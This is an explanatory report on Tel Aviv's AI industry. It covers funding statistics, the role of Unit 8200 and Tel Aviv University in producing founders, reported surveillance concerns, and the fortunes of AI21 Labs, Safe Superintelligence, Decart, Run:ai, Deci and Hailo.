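# Tel Aviv's AI industry, its Unit 8200 founders and its AI safety community

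## Where Tel Aviv's AI founders and money come from

Tel Aviv, Israel's commercial center, has one of the largest concentrations of technology startups outside the United States. Many of these companies build or sell artificial intelligence, and many of their founders trained in military intelligence, especially in Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence and cyber unit, which intercepts and analyzes communications. The city also has a university that has produced many founders, and a small community that works on AI safety, which means preventing serious harm from AI systems, including unintended harm.

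People who argue about Tel Aviv's future in AI hold roughly three views. Some want to build leading models there, others think local companies do better to supply and secure models that others build, and a smaller group would like the city's security and research talent to turn to AI safety. All three plans depend on the same pool of people and largely the same investors. Most statistics about that pool cover Israel as a whole and are easy to mistake for figures about Tel Aviv.

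### The size of the scene

The figure usually quoted comes from *Tel Aviv*, a profile by Startup Genome, a research and advisory firm that ranks startup centers. Its 2026 ranking puts the city fourth in the world, behind Silicon Valley, New York and London, with an "ecosystem value" of about $250 billion, ten times the global average. Startup Genome calculates this value by adding the value of exits (sales of startups and stock market listings) to the valuations of startups from July 2023 to December 2025, so it is neither the amount invested nor a year's output. The valuations of private companies are notional, because they extrapolate from the price investors pay for part of a company to a price for the whole.

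A few deals can therefore change the total a lot. CTech's *Tel Aviv startups raise $14.1 billion as exits reach record $46 billion* gives the city's own figures for 2025. Two sales made up about 86% of that year's exit value: Google's purchase of the cloud security company Wiz for $32 billion and ServiceNow's purchase of Armis, another security company, for $7.75 billion. Wiz alone would account for about an eighth of the $250 billion if Startup Genome counted it at the sale price. The number of exits in the city fell from 169 in 2021 to 80 in 2025.

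The AI part is much smaller. Startup Genome values the city's "AI-native" startups at $22 billion, which puts Tel Aviv fifth in the world. That value grew 24% between the two periods the firm compares, against 161% worldwide. A few American model developers whose valuations soared presumably account for much of the worldwide growth, so most cities would look slow by comparison. Still, Tel Aviv's slower growth casts doubt on the idea that AI is driving the city's rise. The ranking also calls for caution because Tel Aviv Global, the municipal company that promotes the city to investors, is a member of Startup Genome. This doesn't show that the ranking is skewed, but its components deserve more weight than the rank.

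Technology companies operating in Tel Aviv raised $14.1 billion in 2025, 77% more than the year before, according to the municipality, which counts more than 2,600 such companies. One in five residents works in the industry. The city's total is larger than one of the national totals, the $11.1 billion that the data firm IVC and LeumiTech, a bank's high-tech arm, counted for all Israeli technology companies up to December 22 (The Jerusalem Post, 2025). Startup Nation Central, a nonprofit that tracks the sector, put the national total at $15.6 billion, according to CTech's *Israeli startups raised $15.6 billion in 2025* (2025). The trackers disagree about which companies are Israeli and which rounds to include, and the municipality seems to count any technology company with an office in Tel Aviv. Subtracting the city's total from a national one therefore wouldn't show how much companies in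 the rest of Israel raised.

### What counts as an AI company

This problem is worse for AI. The largest estimate for Israel as a whole is in CTech's *Israel's AI industry captures 89% of high-tech investment* (2026), which reports that AI companies raised $11.8 billion in roughly 500 funding rounds in 2025. That was 89% of all high-tech investment, up from 58% in 2024. IVC prepared these figures with DatA-IL, a community that several government bodies run with a partner. Startup Nation Central's estimate is $7.9 billion, up from $4.9 billion in 2024, according to startupim's *The Israeli AI Stack 2026* (2026).

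Most of the gap is probably due to different definitions of an AI company. A broad definition includes a company that sells software to hospitals and uses a language model rented from an American developer to summarize patient records. A stricter one includes only companies whose products wouldn't exist without AI. The strictest includes only companies that build their own AI technology, such as models, chips or computing infrastructure. The Israel Innovation Authority, the government agency that funds research and development, uses the strictest definition and calls these companies "core AI". They took 35% of the money in 2025, according to the company chapter of the agency's *The State of High Tech 2026* (2026), though its preface gives 32.5%. Based on the agency's national total of $14.6 billion, 35% is about $5.1 billion.

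| Who counted | What they counted | AI companies | Raised in 2025 | Share of Israeli high-tech investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatA-IL and IVC | AI companies, broadly | 2,948 (365 of them "core") | $11.8 billion | 89% |
| Startup Nation Central | AI startups, more strictly | more than 2,300 | $7.9 billion | about half |
| Israel Innovation Authority | Core AI only | – | about $5.1 billion | 35% |

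Israel Innovation Authority analysts point to a single $2 billion round by Safe Superintelligence, an AI laboratory with offices in California and Tel Aviv. Their definition implies that they counted it as core AI. If so, even the smallest figure, the core AI share, falls to about a quarter without that round. By a broader measure, startupim finds some sign of AI in 5,802 of the 13,152 Israeli companies in its database. Only eight of them mention a foundation model of their own (a large model, trained on broad data, that people adapt to many uses), though startupim warns that company descriptions are terse and the true number may be higher. The claim that AI companies receive nine-tenths of Israeli high-tech funding is defensible, but that figure mostly covers companies that put AI into a product and is weak evidence of how many can build the underlying technology.

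Much of the money is foreign. Foreign investors supplied 61% of the investment in Tel Aviv companies in 2025, by the municipality's count. The Innovation Authority puts the foreign share of venture capital at 70% for the whole country. Foreign sources also fund 47% of business research and development in Israel, compared with an OECD average of 9%, according to Ynet's *High-tech brain drain grows as thousands of developers leave Israel*. Investors are also putting larger sums into fewer companies. Half of what Israeli startups raised in 2025 came in deals above $100 million. Ynet's *Israeli tech sees bigger funding rounds, fewer deals* (2026) reports that Israeli tech companies raised $8.6 billion in the first half of 2026, up about 45%, in about 35% fewer rounds.

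Some of the work has moved abroad, where the money is. The share of private Israeli high-tech companies' employees who work in Israel fell from 69% to 62% between 2019 and March 2026, and the share of senior executives fell more steeply. The Innovation Authority is unsure whether this is a warning sign or whether companies are just growing closer to their customers, as they ordinarily do.

### How Unit 8200 produces founders

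Estimates of Unit 8200's size range from 5,000 to 10,000 soldiers. Many are conscripts who leave in their early twenties, so the unit steadily supplies the labor market with trained engineers.

Unit 8200's recruitment starts while candidates are still at school. Military service is compulsory for most Jewish Israelis at 18, and the army begins testing pupils a year or two earlier. It invites those with high scores, or with a talent for mathematics, programming or languages, to further exams and interviews, and Unit 8200 is among the first units to choose from them. No company could test most of a country's teenagers for technical ability, as the army does every year.

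After some months of training, a soldier of 19 or 20 may be leading a small team or writing software that analysts rely on the same week. Much of the work is getting machines to sort, translate and search speech, text and network data in volumes too large for any group of people to go through. Many AI and security companies do similar work. Soldiers also get used to being given a problem with no known solution and a deadline for solving it.

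Founders often recruit people they served with, having already seen them work under pressure. The 8200 Alumni Association offers more formal help. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 Alumni Association uses network to support Israeli start-ups* describes mentoring for members who want a first job or have lost one, and efforts to match founders with chief executives and technical heads. The association expected more than 1,200 people at its September 2026 conference. Not all founders leave the army young. Globes' *התא״ל שמציג* (2026) profiles Dror Kashti, who joined the unit as a conscript, served alongside the founders of Wiz, left the army at 47 as a brigadier general and started a security company, Sweet.

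Gili Raanan runs Cyberstarts, a fund with $1.5 billion in assets that made the first investment in the company that had the largest exit in Israeli high-tech history. Raanan said in an interview with Zehorai (2026), in *באתי להפוך עליכם שולחן*, that he decides whether to invest based only on the person in front of him. Startups at that stage usually have no product or revenue to examine, so the opinion of someone who served with the founder counts for a lot.

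In September 2026, Idan Nurick, chief executive of the spyware maker Paragon, was planning a new security company with Ehud Schneorson, a former commander of Unit 8200. A lieutenant colonel who was still leaving the army was expected to join them. Gilad (2026) reported in *השותפים לשעבר של אהוד ברק בדרך להקמת חברת סייבר חדשה* that the American venture firm Sequoia had already committed in principle to invest. Globes' *Paragon founder set to launch new cyber startup* (2026) put the valuation of the company, which did not yet exist, in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

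Nadav Zafrir, a former commander of Unit 8200, founded the Tel Aviv investment firm Team8 in 2014 with two fellow veterans of the unit. Team8 develops ideas for companies itself, whereas an ordinary venture fund waits for founders to bring them. Its researchers look for a weakness that large companies would pay to fix, then test the idea with a group of corporate security chiefs, some of whom may become the first customers. Team8 then recruits founders, often from the unit, and provides the first capital and help with hiring and sales. It began with cybersecurity and later added data and AI, finance, and health. The founders take on less risk than they would alone, but they give up a larger share of the company than a normal first investor would ask for, and some of the freedom to choose what to build.

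Nobody seems to have published a count of Unit 8200 veterans who became founders that explains its method, although percentages are often quoted. The closest count is of Unit 81, a smaller and more secretive unit that builds technology for commandos and spies. In 2021 the business newspaper Calcalist counted 100 Unit 81 veterans who had founded 50 companies over the previous decade.

Even a good count of 8200 founders would not show how much the unit adds. It picks teenagers who were already likely to do well, and some of them would have founded companies if they had served elsewhere or not at all. Separating the effect of training from that of selection would require comparing the unit's veterans with conscripts who scored equally well but served in other units, and the army does not publish that data. The alumni network and investors' preference for 8200 veterans make the effect of training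 even harder to isolate, because they would help an alumnus who had learned nothing.

### Objections to the army route

If serving in Unit 8200 helps people get jobs and funding, it matters who can join. Arab citizens make up about a fifth of Israel's population, and most do not serve in the army. Most ultra-Orthodox men have long stayed out as well. Among those who do enlist, pupils from well-funded schools in the center of the country arrive better prepared for the tests. Defenders reply that the army, unlike many elite universities, selects on ability and charges nothing. They also point to Magshimim, an after-school program that teaches programming and cyber skills to teenagers in poorer and more remote towns. Yulia Bassan, who heads the alumni association, told The Jerusalem Post that its work is "not necessarily only for those who served in the unit". These efforts can help a teenager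 in a southern desert town, but they do much less for someone who will never enlist. Investors who hire and fund through army friendships extend that exclusion to startups.

The other objection is to the work the soldiers do while they learn. In August 2025 The Guardian's *A million calls an hour*, an investigation with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, described a system that stored recordings of millions of phone calls a day by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The recordings were kept on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. At a meeting in late 2021, Yossi Sariel, then the unit's commander, had won the support of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for a separate area within Azure.

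AI is involved because there are too many calls for people to listen to. The OECD's *Microsoft Cloud and AI Tools Used in Israeli Mass Surveillance* (2025) classifies the case as an AI incident, on the grounds that the unit used AI to identify threats and that the results were used to justify arrests, blackmail and lethal strikes. The OECD record relies on the press investigation and adds no independent evidence. Earlier in 2025, the same outlets had reported that the unit was training a large language model on intercepted Arabic conversations.

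Microsoft's response offers some confirmation. On August 15 Microsoft (2025) opened a formal review under an outside law firm and said its standard terms prohibit storing data from mass surveillance of civilians. On September 25 Brad Smith, the company's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that it had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of the defense ministry. AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reported that the review had found the unit was using Microsoft's products to help carry out mass surveillance. The cut-off was partial, and in October Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) published a letter from several rights groups asking the company to suspend all business that contributes to abuses by Israeli authorities. The surveillance may also have continued, since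 the Guardian reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud.

The Israeli military says it acts within international law and its intelligence work exists to stop attacks. But 43 veterans and reservists of Unit 8200 signed a public letter in 2014 refusing to take part in operations against Palestinians, because the surveillance covered people with no connection to violence.

The implications for the founders are less clear. A veteran who left the unit in 2015 and now sells fraud detection had no part in the Azure project, and it would be unfair to treat every alumni company as an extension of it. But the two are not always so separate. Sariel, who also commanded the unit during the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, has since left the army and started an AI company, Alma Labs. He registered it in February 2026, and it is pursuing contracts with Israeli government agencies,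 according to The Yeshiva World's *EX-8200 CHIEF* (2026).

### Tel Aviv University

The city's other source of founders is Tel Aviv University. PitchBook, which tracks private investment, ranks universities by how many of their former students founded companies backed by venture capital. Tel Aviv University's *Major Achievement* (2026) reports that the university ranks seventh in the world and first outside the United States. The ranking doesn't show whether the university or the army deserves the credit, because most Israelis serve before they study and many of the university's founders must also be veterans of intelligence units.

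The university's AI research is concentrated in the Blavatnik School of Computer Science. Jonathan Berant, Amir Globerson and Mor Geva work there on language models, and Geva's research on how these models store knowledge is also relevant to AI safety. Yishay Mansour and Nadav Cohen study the theory of machine learning. Mansour works especially on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Daniel Cohen-Or and Lior Wolf are known for computer graphics and vision. The university's cross-faculty Center for AI and Data Science, TAD, supports projects that combine machine learning with fields such as medicine or the social sciences, and connects companies with researchers.

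The army, the companies and the state also meet at Tel Aviv University. The alumni association chose the university's campus for its 2026 conference. The university's Blavatnik Interdisciplinary Cyber Research Center runs AI Week, Cyber Week and the newer DefenseTech Week. *Standing Still Is Not an Option When It Comes to AI*, on the center's site, collects highlights from AI Week 2024. According to Startup Genome, Cyber Week drew participants from more than 90 countries in 2025, a year when Israel was at war.

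## The attempt to build leading AI models in Tel Aviv: AI21, Safe Superintelligence and Decart

The most ambitious plan for Tel Aviv is to build frontier models there, meaning foundation models that are among the most capable of their time. Safe Superintelligence, whose $2 billion round greatly raised the 2025 investment figures, says it has an office in Tel Aviv because it has "deep roots and the ability to recruit top technical talent" there. Dean Leitersdorf, a founder of the video-model company Decart, has wanted from the start to build something on the scale of Google or Meta, according to Calcalist's *What made Anthropic walk away from the $6 billion Decart deal?* Some of the ambition is national. Calcalist reported that a speaker on a panel with Leitersdorf at a conference in September 2025 talked of "building Israel into a world power".

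The argument for building leading AI models in Tel Aviv is that a few dozen very good researchers can design a new kind of model, and the city has an unusual number of them close together. The money and computers can come from abroad, since foreign investors already supply most of the city's technology funding and a laboratory can rent chips in a data center on another continent. But researchers can move too, and a company that relies on foreign money and computers has little to keep it in Tel Aviv once a buyer wants its staff in California.

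### AI21 Labs

Amnon Shashua, Yoav Shoham and Ori Goshen founded AI21 Labs in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Shashua had already founded Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and Shoham had led Stanford University's AI laboratory. In 2021 the company released Jurassic-1, a language model whose largest version had 178 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3. For a while AI21 sold access to one of the largest language models available to the public, which is probably the closest Tel Aviv has come to the frontier of AI.

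Its next family of models, Jamba, which first appeared in March 2024, was designed instead to process long documents efficiently. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Almost all language models are transformers, whose attention layers let each new token draw on every earlier one. To avoid repeating calculations, a transformer stores two sets of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every attention layer. This cache grows with the length of the text, and for a very long document it can take up more memory than the model itself, if the model is small.

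Mamba, a design that Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in 2023, does not use the cache. A Mamba layer keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it with each token, so its memory use does not grow with the length of the text. But a fixed summary loses detail. AI21's researchers found that a model with only Mamba layers was poor at inferring the expected answer format from examples in its prompt, so they kept a few attention layers. Jamba has 32 layers in four blocks, each with one attention layer and seven Mamba layers.

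Every second layer also uses a "mixture of experts", which has 16 networks instead of the usual one. A small router sends each token through two of them. Jamba therefore uses only about 12 billion of its 52 billion parameters for any one token, which reduces computation.

The memory saving is easy to work out. For each token, one of Jamba's attention layers stores a key and a value. Each consists of 8 vectors of 128 numbers, at two bytes per number, which makes 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 4,096 bytes. Four attention layers need 16,384 bytes per token, and a text of 256,000 tokens needs about 4 gigabytes. If all 32 layers used attention, the cache would take 32 gigabytes. AI21's paper on Jamba makes the same comparison with two other models:

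| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Attention layers | Cache at 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (Meta) | 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 32 | 128 GB |
| Mixtral (Mistral) | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion | 32 | 32 GB |
| Jamba (AI21) | 52 billion | 12 billion | 4 | 4 GB |

Llama 2 has the largest cache because each of its attention layers stores four times as many vectors per token as Mixtral's or Jamba's. At one byte per parameter, Jamba takes up about 52 gigabytes, so a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold the model and a 4-gigabyte cache, but not a 32-gigabyte one.

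This was good engineering, and it made Jamba cheaper to run but no more capable than its rivals. On standard tests Jamba scored about the same as Mixtral and well below GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. By 2024 AI21 was no longer competing to build the best model.

The cheaper one didn't sell well either. AI21 completed its last funding round in 2023, raising $200 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion. Calcalist's *AI21 Labs*, a running list of the newspaper's coverage, documents the company's decline. In May 2025 AI21 was reportedly raising $300 million, but the round never closed. By December Nvidia was in advanced talks to buy the company for $2–3 billion, mainly for its staff. Nvidia pulled out, and in April 2026 Nebius, a cloud company with a large development center in Tel Aviv, was negotiating instead, according to Globes' *Nebius in talks to acquire AI21 Labs*. Those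 talks also failed.

On May 18, 2026, AI21 told 110 of its 180 employees that they would lose their jobs. Most of them worked in Israel, according to Ynet's *Amnon Shashua’s AI firm cuts over 60% of staff*. The company also stopped selling its models as separate products, saying they didn't bring in enough income. Calcalist's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers* reported that AI21 would halt development of Jamba, but Globes' *Shashua’s AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees* reported that the remaining staff were still improving the language models' algorithms. Both reports could be true if that work now serves AI21's other product, Maestro.

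Maestro is for companies that use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. These companies must choose which models and tools an agent uses, in what order, and how to check the results, and there are too many combinations to try by hand. Calcalist's *AI21 cuts more than 60% of its workforce in major strategic overhaul* describes how Maestro predicts the cost and chance of success of each combination, then runs simulations to find the best one. AI21 doesn't need a leading model of its own to do this.

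AI21 says it has signed contracts worth tens of millions of dollars for Maestro, including one with Nebius. Calcalist's sources said instead that Nebius was paying tens of millions for much of the engineering team, which would move to Nebius's offices in Tel Aviv. AI21 denies that it was sold. Shashua left in July, after nine years, and there seems to have been no significant news of AI21 since.

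The usual explanation for the failure is lack of capital, since training models that can compete with OpenAI's takes enormous spending on computers. But the shortage of money seems to be partly a result of weak sales, which investors could see. AI21 also fell behind companies closer to its own size. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells to businesses as AI21 did, has raised more than $2 billion and reportedly brings in about $200 million a year. Mistral, in France, brings in about $400 million. Estimates put AI21's revenue below $50 million for several years. Neither Cohere nor Mistral is American, so distance from Silicon Valley can't fully explain why AI21 fell behind.

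AI21 also blamed the war in Israel for some of its trouble raising money. But investors put billions of dollars into other Israeli technology companies in the same period, including Decart, which was building its own models.

The remaining explanation is AI21's products and their timing. AI21 split its effort between business customers and Wordtune, a writing assistant for consumers that it stopped developing in April 2025. It bet that companies would pay for specialized models that made fewer false statements, while competitors sold general models that kept improving. It had also put Jamba's parameters online for anyone to download, which probably made it harder to charge for the model. People close to the company told Calcalist that they had understood two years earlier that agents were the future, yet Maestro only went on sale in 2025. Shashua had also helped found another AI company,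 AAI, in late 2023 and was giving it increasing attention. A lack of capital probably kept AI21 from matching OpenAI, but these choices seem to better explain why it didn't become another Cohere.

### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has no customers, so it doesn't face AI21's problem with them. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Sutskever grew up in Israel, studied at its Open University and moved to Canada with his family at 16. On its website, the company promises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning an AI far more capable than people. It plans to release no other products first, to avoid distraction. SSI plans to increase its models' capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, but it hasn't publicly explained how it would tell whether safety was ahead.

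Investors have put billions of dollars into this plan. *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, lists $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, and $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026. These add up to $8 billion, though other counts come to about $7 billion. Nvidia's contribution is uncertain. NVIDIA (2026) called its investment "substantial" without giving a figure and said access to its newest systems would increase SSI's computing power by an order of magnitude.

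Nvidia invested in SSI after a rare look at its research and spoke of significant milestones, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). This is the best outside evidence that SSI has found something, but it is weak because Nvidia sells chips, and some of its money will presumably come back as orders for them.

Sutskever has spoken about the science only in general terms. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, in which developers made progress mainly with more data and larger computers. He argued that research would matter most again from 2026. If he is right, that strengthens the case for building leading models in Tel Aviv, because a small group with better ideas could beat a larger one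 with more chips. But Sutskever justified the Nvidia deal by saying that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up", so even SSI expects to need very large computers once it has the ideas.

Sutskever has also talked about continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its initial training. According to The Decoder, he imagines a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that knows fairly little at first but can learn any job, becoming competent through trial and error after its release. This partly conflicts with a plan to release nothing until the superintelligence is ready and safe. In the same interview he softened the plan, saying that even the direct route would involve a gradual release.

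In August 2026 people made much more specific claims based on these remarks. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that SSI would launch its first model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, another SSI investor, then announced that he had access to the most important model of the year, but didn't name it. *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, shows people combining these hints with an unverified rumor that a smaller laboratory had made a breakthrough in continual learning. By August 26, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) was describing a model that updates its own parameters while reading a document, and expected it to launch by early the next week, though SSI had confirmed none of these claims.

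SSI doesn't seem to have released any model, product or paper by early December 2026. In the fall, FutureSearch gave an 8% chance that SSI would publish or announce anything before the end of the year, and a 42% chance that it would still have shown nothing by the end of 2028. SSI may have a strong model that it keeps to itself, but outsiders have no way of testing it, so it can't be the basis for claiming that people in Tel Aviv can build a frontier model.

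It is also hard to tell how much of SSI's work happens in Tel Aviv. SSI describes itself as an American company with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. In February 2025, Globes' *AI startup Safe Superintelligence leases Tel Aviv offices* reported that SSI had leased at most half a floor, about 830 square meters, in the Midtown tower, and that the local team would not be very large. Two months later, Globes' *SSI hiring dozens in Israel* (2025) reported that it was hiring "many dozens" in the city. The first group of computer scientists and mathematicians hired there was supposed to build SSI's first model. One of them, Yair Carmon, had taken unpaid leave from Tel Aviv University. Employees did not list the job on LinkedIn, and many worked from home for secrecy.

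SSI had a little over 50 employees in total in August 2026, so it either hired far fewer people in Tel Aviv than planned or has most of its staff there. The first seems more likely. SSI was looking mainly for people who had doctorates or were close to finishing one. Globes put the number of suitable Israelis in the hundreds, and Microsoft, Nvidia and others were trying to hire the same people. That may be a lot for a small country, but a few large employers could hire them all.

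### Decart

Decart chose a kind of model that fewer companies were building. Leitersdorf and Moshe Shalev, who had served together in Unit 8200, founded it in Tel Aviv in 2023 with Leitersdorf's brother Orian. On October 31, 2024, Decart released Oasis with the American chip startup Etched. Oasis looked like the building game Minecraft, but it had no game engine, the program that normally stores the map, applies the rules and draws the picture. A single AI model trained on videos did all of this, as Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Decart* explained at the launch.

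The model produced the game one frame at a time. It started each frame as random noise and removed the noise in steps, guided by the most recent frames and the player's latest key press or mouse movement. Each finished frame then helped guide the next. When the player walked toward a tree, the tree grew larger because that was what usually happened in the training videos after someone pressed that key, not because the program kept a record of the tree's position and size.

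Oasis ran at about 20 frames per second, which left about 50 milliseconds to generate each frame. Most video models of the time took far longer to generate a clip than the clip lasted. The same design made Oasis's scenes inconsistent. It had no map and used only a short stretch of recent frames, so a player who looked away from a mountain and turned back could find a lake there.

It was popular anyway. Calcalist reported a million users within three days, and *世界模型小天才，套现500亿离场* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, counts five million within a week. Many of them must have come once out of curiosity, and Decart hasn't disclosed how many customers pay for its models. Its early revenue came largely from the Decart Optimization Stack, software that gets more work out of AI chips. Decart started with this software and then used it to develop models such as Oasis. Selling the software already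 brought in tens of millions of dollars in 2025, according to an account on the website of the Technion, an Israeli university.

The models also moved toward business uses. Lucy edits live video so that a person on camera can appear in different clothes or as someone else. Decart's *The Live AI Lab the World Runs On* presents Oasis 3 as a simulator for robots, drones and self-driving vehicles. Calcalist's *Nvidia backs Israeli AI unicorn Decart in $300 million funding round* reported that Decart raised $300 million in May 2026 from investors including Nvidia, at a valuation of about $4 billion. The round brought Decart's total funding to more than $450 million.

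By August, Decart was for sale. Nvidia held the first serious talks, but the founders preferred Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, even at a lower price. Fortune's *Anthropic said in talks to buy startup Decart for 6 billion* (2026) reported that Decart's optimization software could help Anthropic serve more customers with the computers it already had. Anthropic withdrew in early September after examining the company in detail.

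Globes' *Due diligence and move to US derailed Decart acquisition* cited sources close to Decart who said that Anthropic wanted the center of operations in San Francisco and the founders refused to leave Tel Aviv. If they are right, the founders' attachment to the city nearly prevented the sale. But this account is favorable to Decart, and neither company commented. Calcalist raised other possible explanations, including that the software worked less well at very large scale, or that Anthropic decided it could write something similar itself.

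Amazon signed an agreement in November to buy the optimization software for about $7.5 billion, and the three founders and their researchers and engineers will join the company. Amazon had been using the software on its Trainium chips since 2025, so its decision to buy makes it less likely that the software was a disappointment. Globes' *Amazon confirms Decart acquisition* (2026) reports that the founders must stay for five years to collect their full share. It also says Amazon is paying in shares, while i24NEWS's *Amazon buys Decart's chip optimization technology for $7.5 billion* (2026) reports a mixture of cash and stock. The deal still needs regulatory clearance.

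Amazon is not buying Decart's AI models, according to a source quoted by Bloomberg and cited in *Amazon buys Decart’s AI tech and founders for about $7.5bn* (Dina, 2026). Such companies are also being sold outside Tel Aviv. World Labs, an American company that also built world models (AI models that simulate an environment a user can act in), had agreed about two months earlier to sell itself to the chipmaker AMD for $8.2 billion. But Decart's price came from software that makes other companies' models cheaper to run. If the sale goes through, Lucy and Oasis will lose the people who built them, and it is unclear who would develop them further.

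## Supplying and securing AI built elsewhere: chips, foreign research centers and security startups

Many Tel Aviv investors think the city's advantage lies in products like Decart's optimization software. Lian Swirsky of Ibex Investors argued in Calcalist that a few giants increasingly dominate the race to build frontier models, while the race to remove AI's bottlenecks is "far more open". *The AI Shovel Paradox*, a post on the investor blog VC Cafe, sums up this view as "Build the shovels, not the mines". On this view, Israeli startups are unlikely to beat Microsoft or Google at training frontier models, but they can sell software and chips that make everyone's AI faster and cheaper.

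Ronen Dar and Omri Geller, who sold their company Run:ai to the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote in *The great opportunity of the Israeli AI ecosystem* (2025) that people already see Israel as a world leader in AI infrastructure, and that it could repeat in AI its success in cybersecurity. The government's plans are similar. Its strategy doesn't aim to train the world's largest foundation models, according to VC Cafe's *Israel’s 2026 National AI Strategy* (2026).

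Many of the people making this case invest in such companies. Judah Taub runs Hetz Ventures, which backed one of the security startups described below. In *The wrong AI race*, he conceded that Israel will never have the most chips or data centers but said the most important AI companies could still start there. Zvi, his colleague at Hetz, is less sure about infrastructure and asked in *Is Israel missing the AI infrastructure wave?* whether the country can win a meaningful share of it.

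A supplier needs much less capital than a model developer and doesn't have to guess which developer will win, since it can sell to all of them. But a large customer can often write the same software itself or buy the supplier, so a successful one may not stay independent for long.

### Getting more out of chips: Run:ai, Deci and Hailo

Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are expensive and often idle. A team may reserve more than it needs now to be sure of having enough later, while another team's work waits. Run:ai's software guarantees each team a quota of GPUs, lends out any the team isn't using and takes them back when the team needs them.

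The software also moves jobs between machines when free GPUs are too scattered for a new job to use. In NVIDIA's example, three machines have eight GPUs each, with two free in machine 1, two in machine 2 and three in machine 3. New job A needs four GPUs in one machine, and new job B, which has priority, needs three. Job B fits in machine 3. To make room for job A, the scheduler moves a small job that uses two GPUs from machine 1 to machine 2, which leaves four free in machine 1.

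| GPUs in use | At first | After B starts | After the small job moves | After A starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Machine 2 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Machine 3 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 17 | 20 | 20 | 24 |

The share of GPUs in use rises from 71% to 100%. Real jobs rarely fit together so neatly, and moving a training job usually means stopping it and resuming from its last saved state. Still, a company that has spent $100 million on GPUs would gain a lot from using them even a tenth more.

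Dar and Geller met at Tel Aviv University and founded Run:ai in 2018. Their first product was overengineered and sold poorly, so they scrapped it and concentrated on managing GPUs. Nvidia announced in April 2024 that it would buy the company and completed the purchase that December for a reported $700 million (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia completes $700M Run:ai acquisition following antitrust scrutiny*, 2024). Run:ai had raised $118 million. Nvidia later released the code for Run:ai's scheduler for anyone to use.

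Deci, founded in the Tel Aviv area in 2019, made AI models smaller and faster. Nvidia bought it in the spring of 2024 for a reported $300 million. Deci's software searched for a model design that would run quickly on a particular chip while losing little accuracy. If a model has 32 layers and there are ten versions of each, ranging from the full layer to one that does almost nothing, there are 10<sup>32</sup> possible designs, far too many to train and compare.

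Deci didn't publish its search method in full, but after the sale its founders and other Nvidia researchers described a method called Puzzle. They trained each replacement layer separately to imitate the original, then measured how much accuracy the model lost and how much time it saved with that layer swapped in. In the example above, this would take 320 measurements. A program then picks the combination that meets the speed target with the smallest total loss of accuracy, and more training lets the chosen layers adjust to one another. The method assumes that the separate losses roughly add up, which may not be true. Even so, it cut a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 51 billion parameters, which about doubled its speed and kept about 98% of its benchmark accuracy.

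Hailo designed chips for running AI on a device instead of in a data center. A security camera with one of these chips can recognize a person without sending video anywhere, which reduces delay and saves bandwidth and power. Moving data in and out of memory often takes more time and energy than the calculations do. Peddie (2026) explained in *Microchip acquires edge AI leader Hailo* that Hailo mixes memory and computing units on the chip. Its compiler, the program that prepares a model to run on the chip, analyzes each model and assigns these resources so that data moves as little as possible.

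Four veterans of an elite army technology unit founded Hailo in Tel Aviv in 2017, and by 2021 investors valued it at $1 billion. In June 2026, two years after promoting plans for a stock market listing, it cut about 110 jobs, half its workforce (Schwiger, *Hailo Lays Off Half Its Workforce*, 2026). A planned merger with a listed shell company had also collapsed (CTech, *Microchip acquires Hailo after Israeli AI chip startup's dramatic fall*). The American chipmaker Microchip completed its purchase of Hailo on September 21, 2026, for an undisclosed price. Globes called the price small and expected most of the remaining 110 employees to move to a new Microchip development center in Israel (*Microchip buys Israeli edge AI chipmaker Hailo*, 2026).

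Customers liked the technology, but not enough of them placed large orders. Hailo had more than 100 customers, many in China and elsewhere in East Asia, yet struggled to produce significant revenue. It also had a community of 10,000 developers, but Peddie notes that 80% of them worked with the Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer popular with hobbyists. Peddie counted 181 companies making AI processors, which suggests the market was crowded. Hailo raised almost three times as much as Run:ai and apparently sold for much less. Chips are riskier than software because a company must pay to design each generation before it knows how many it will sell.

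### Foreign research centers

Nvidia was already a large employer in Israel when it bought Run:ai and Deci. The city counted 190 multinational corporations in Tel Aviv in 2025, 12% more than the year before, and 23 new foreign research and development centers, according to CTech. Israel as a whole has more than 400 such centers, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *AI Strategy 2026* (2026).

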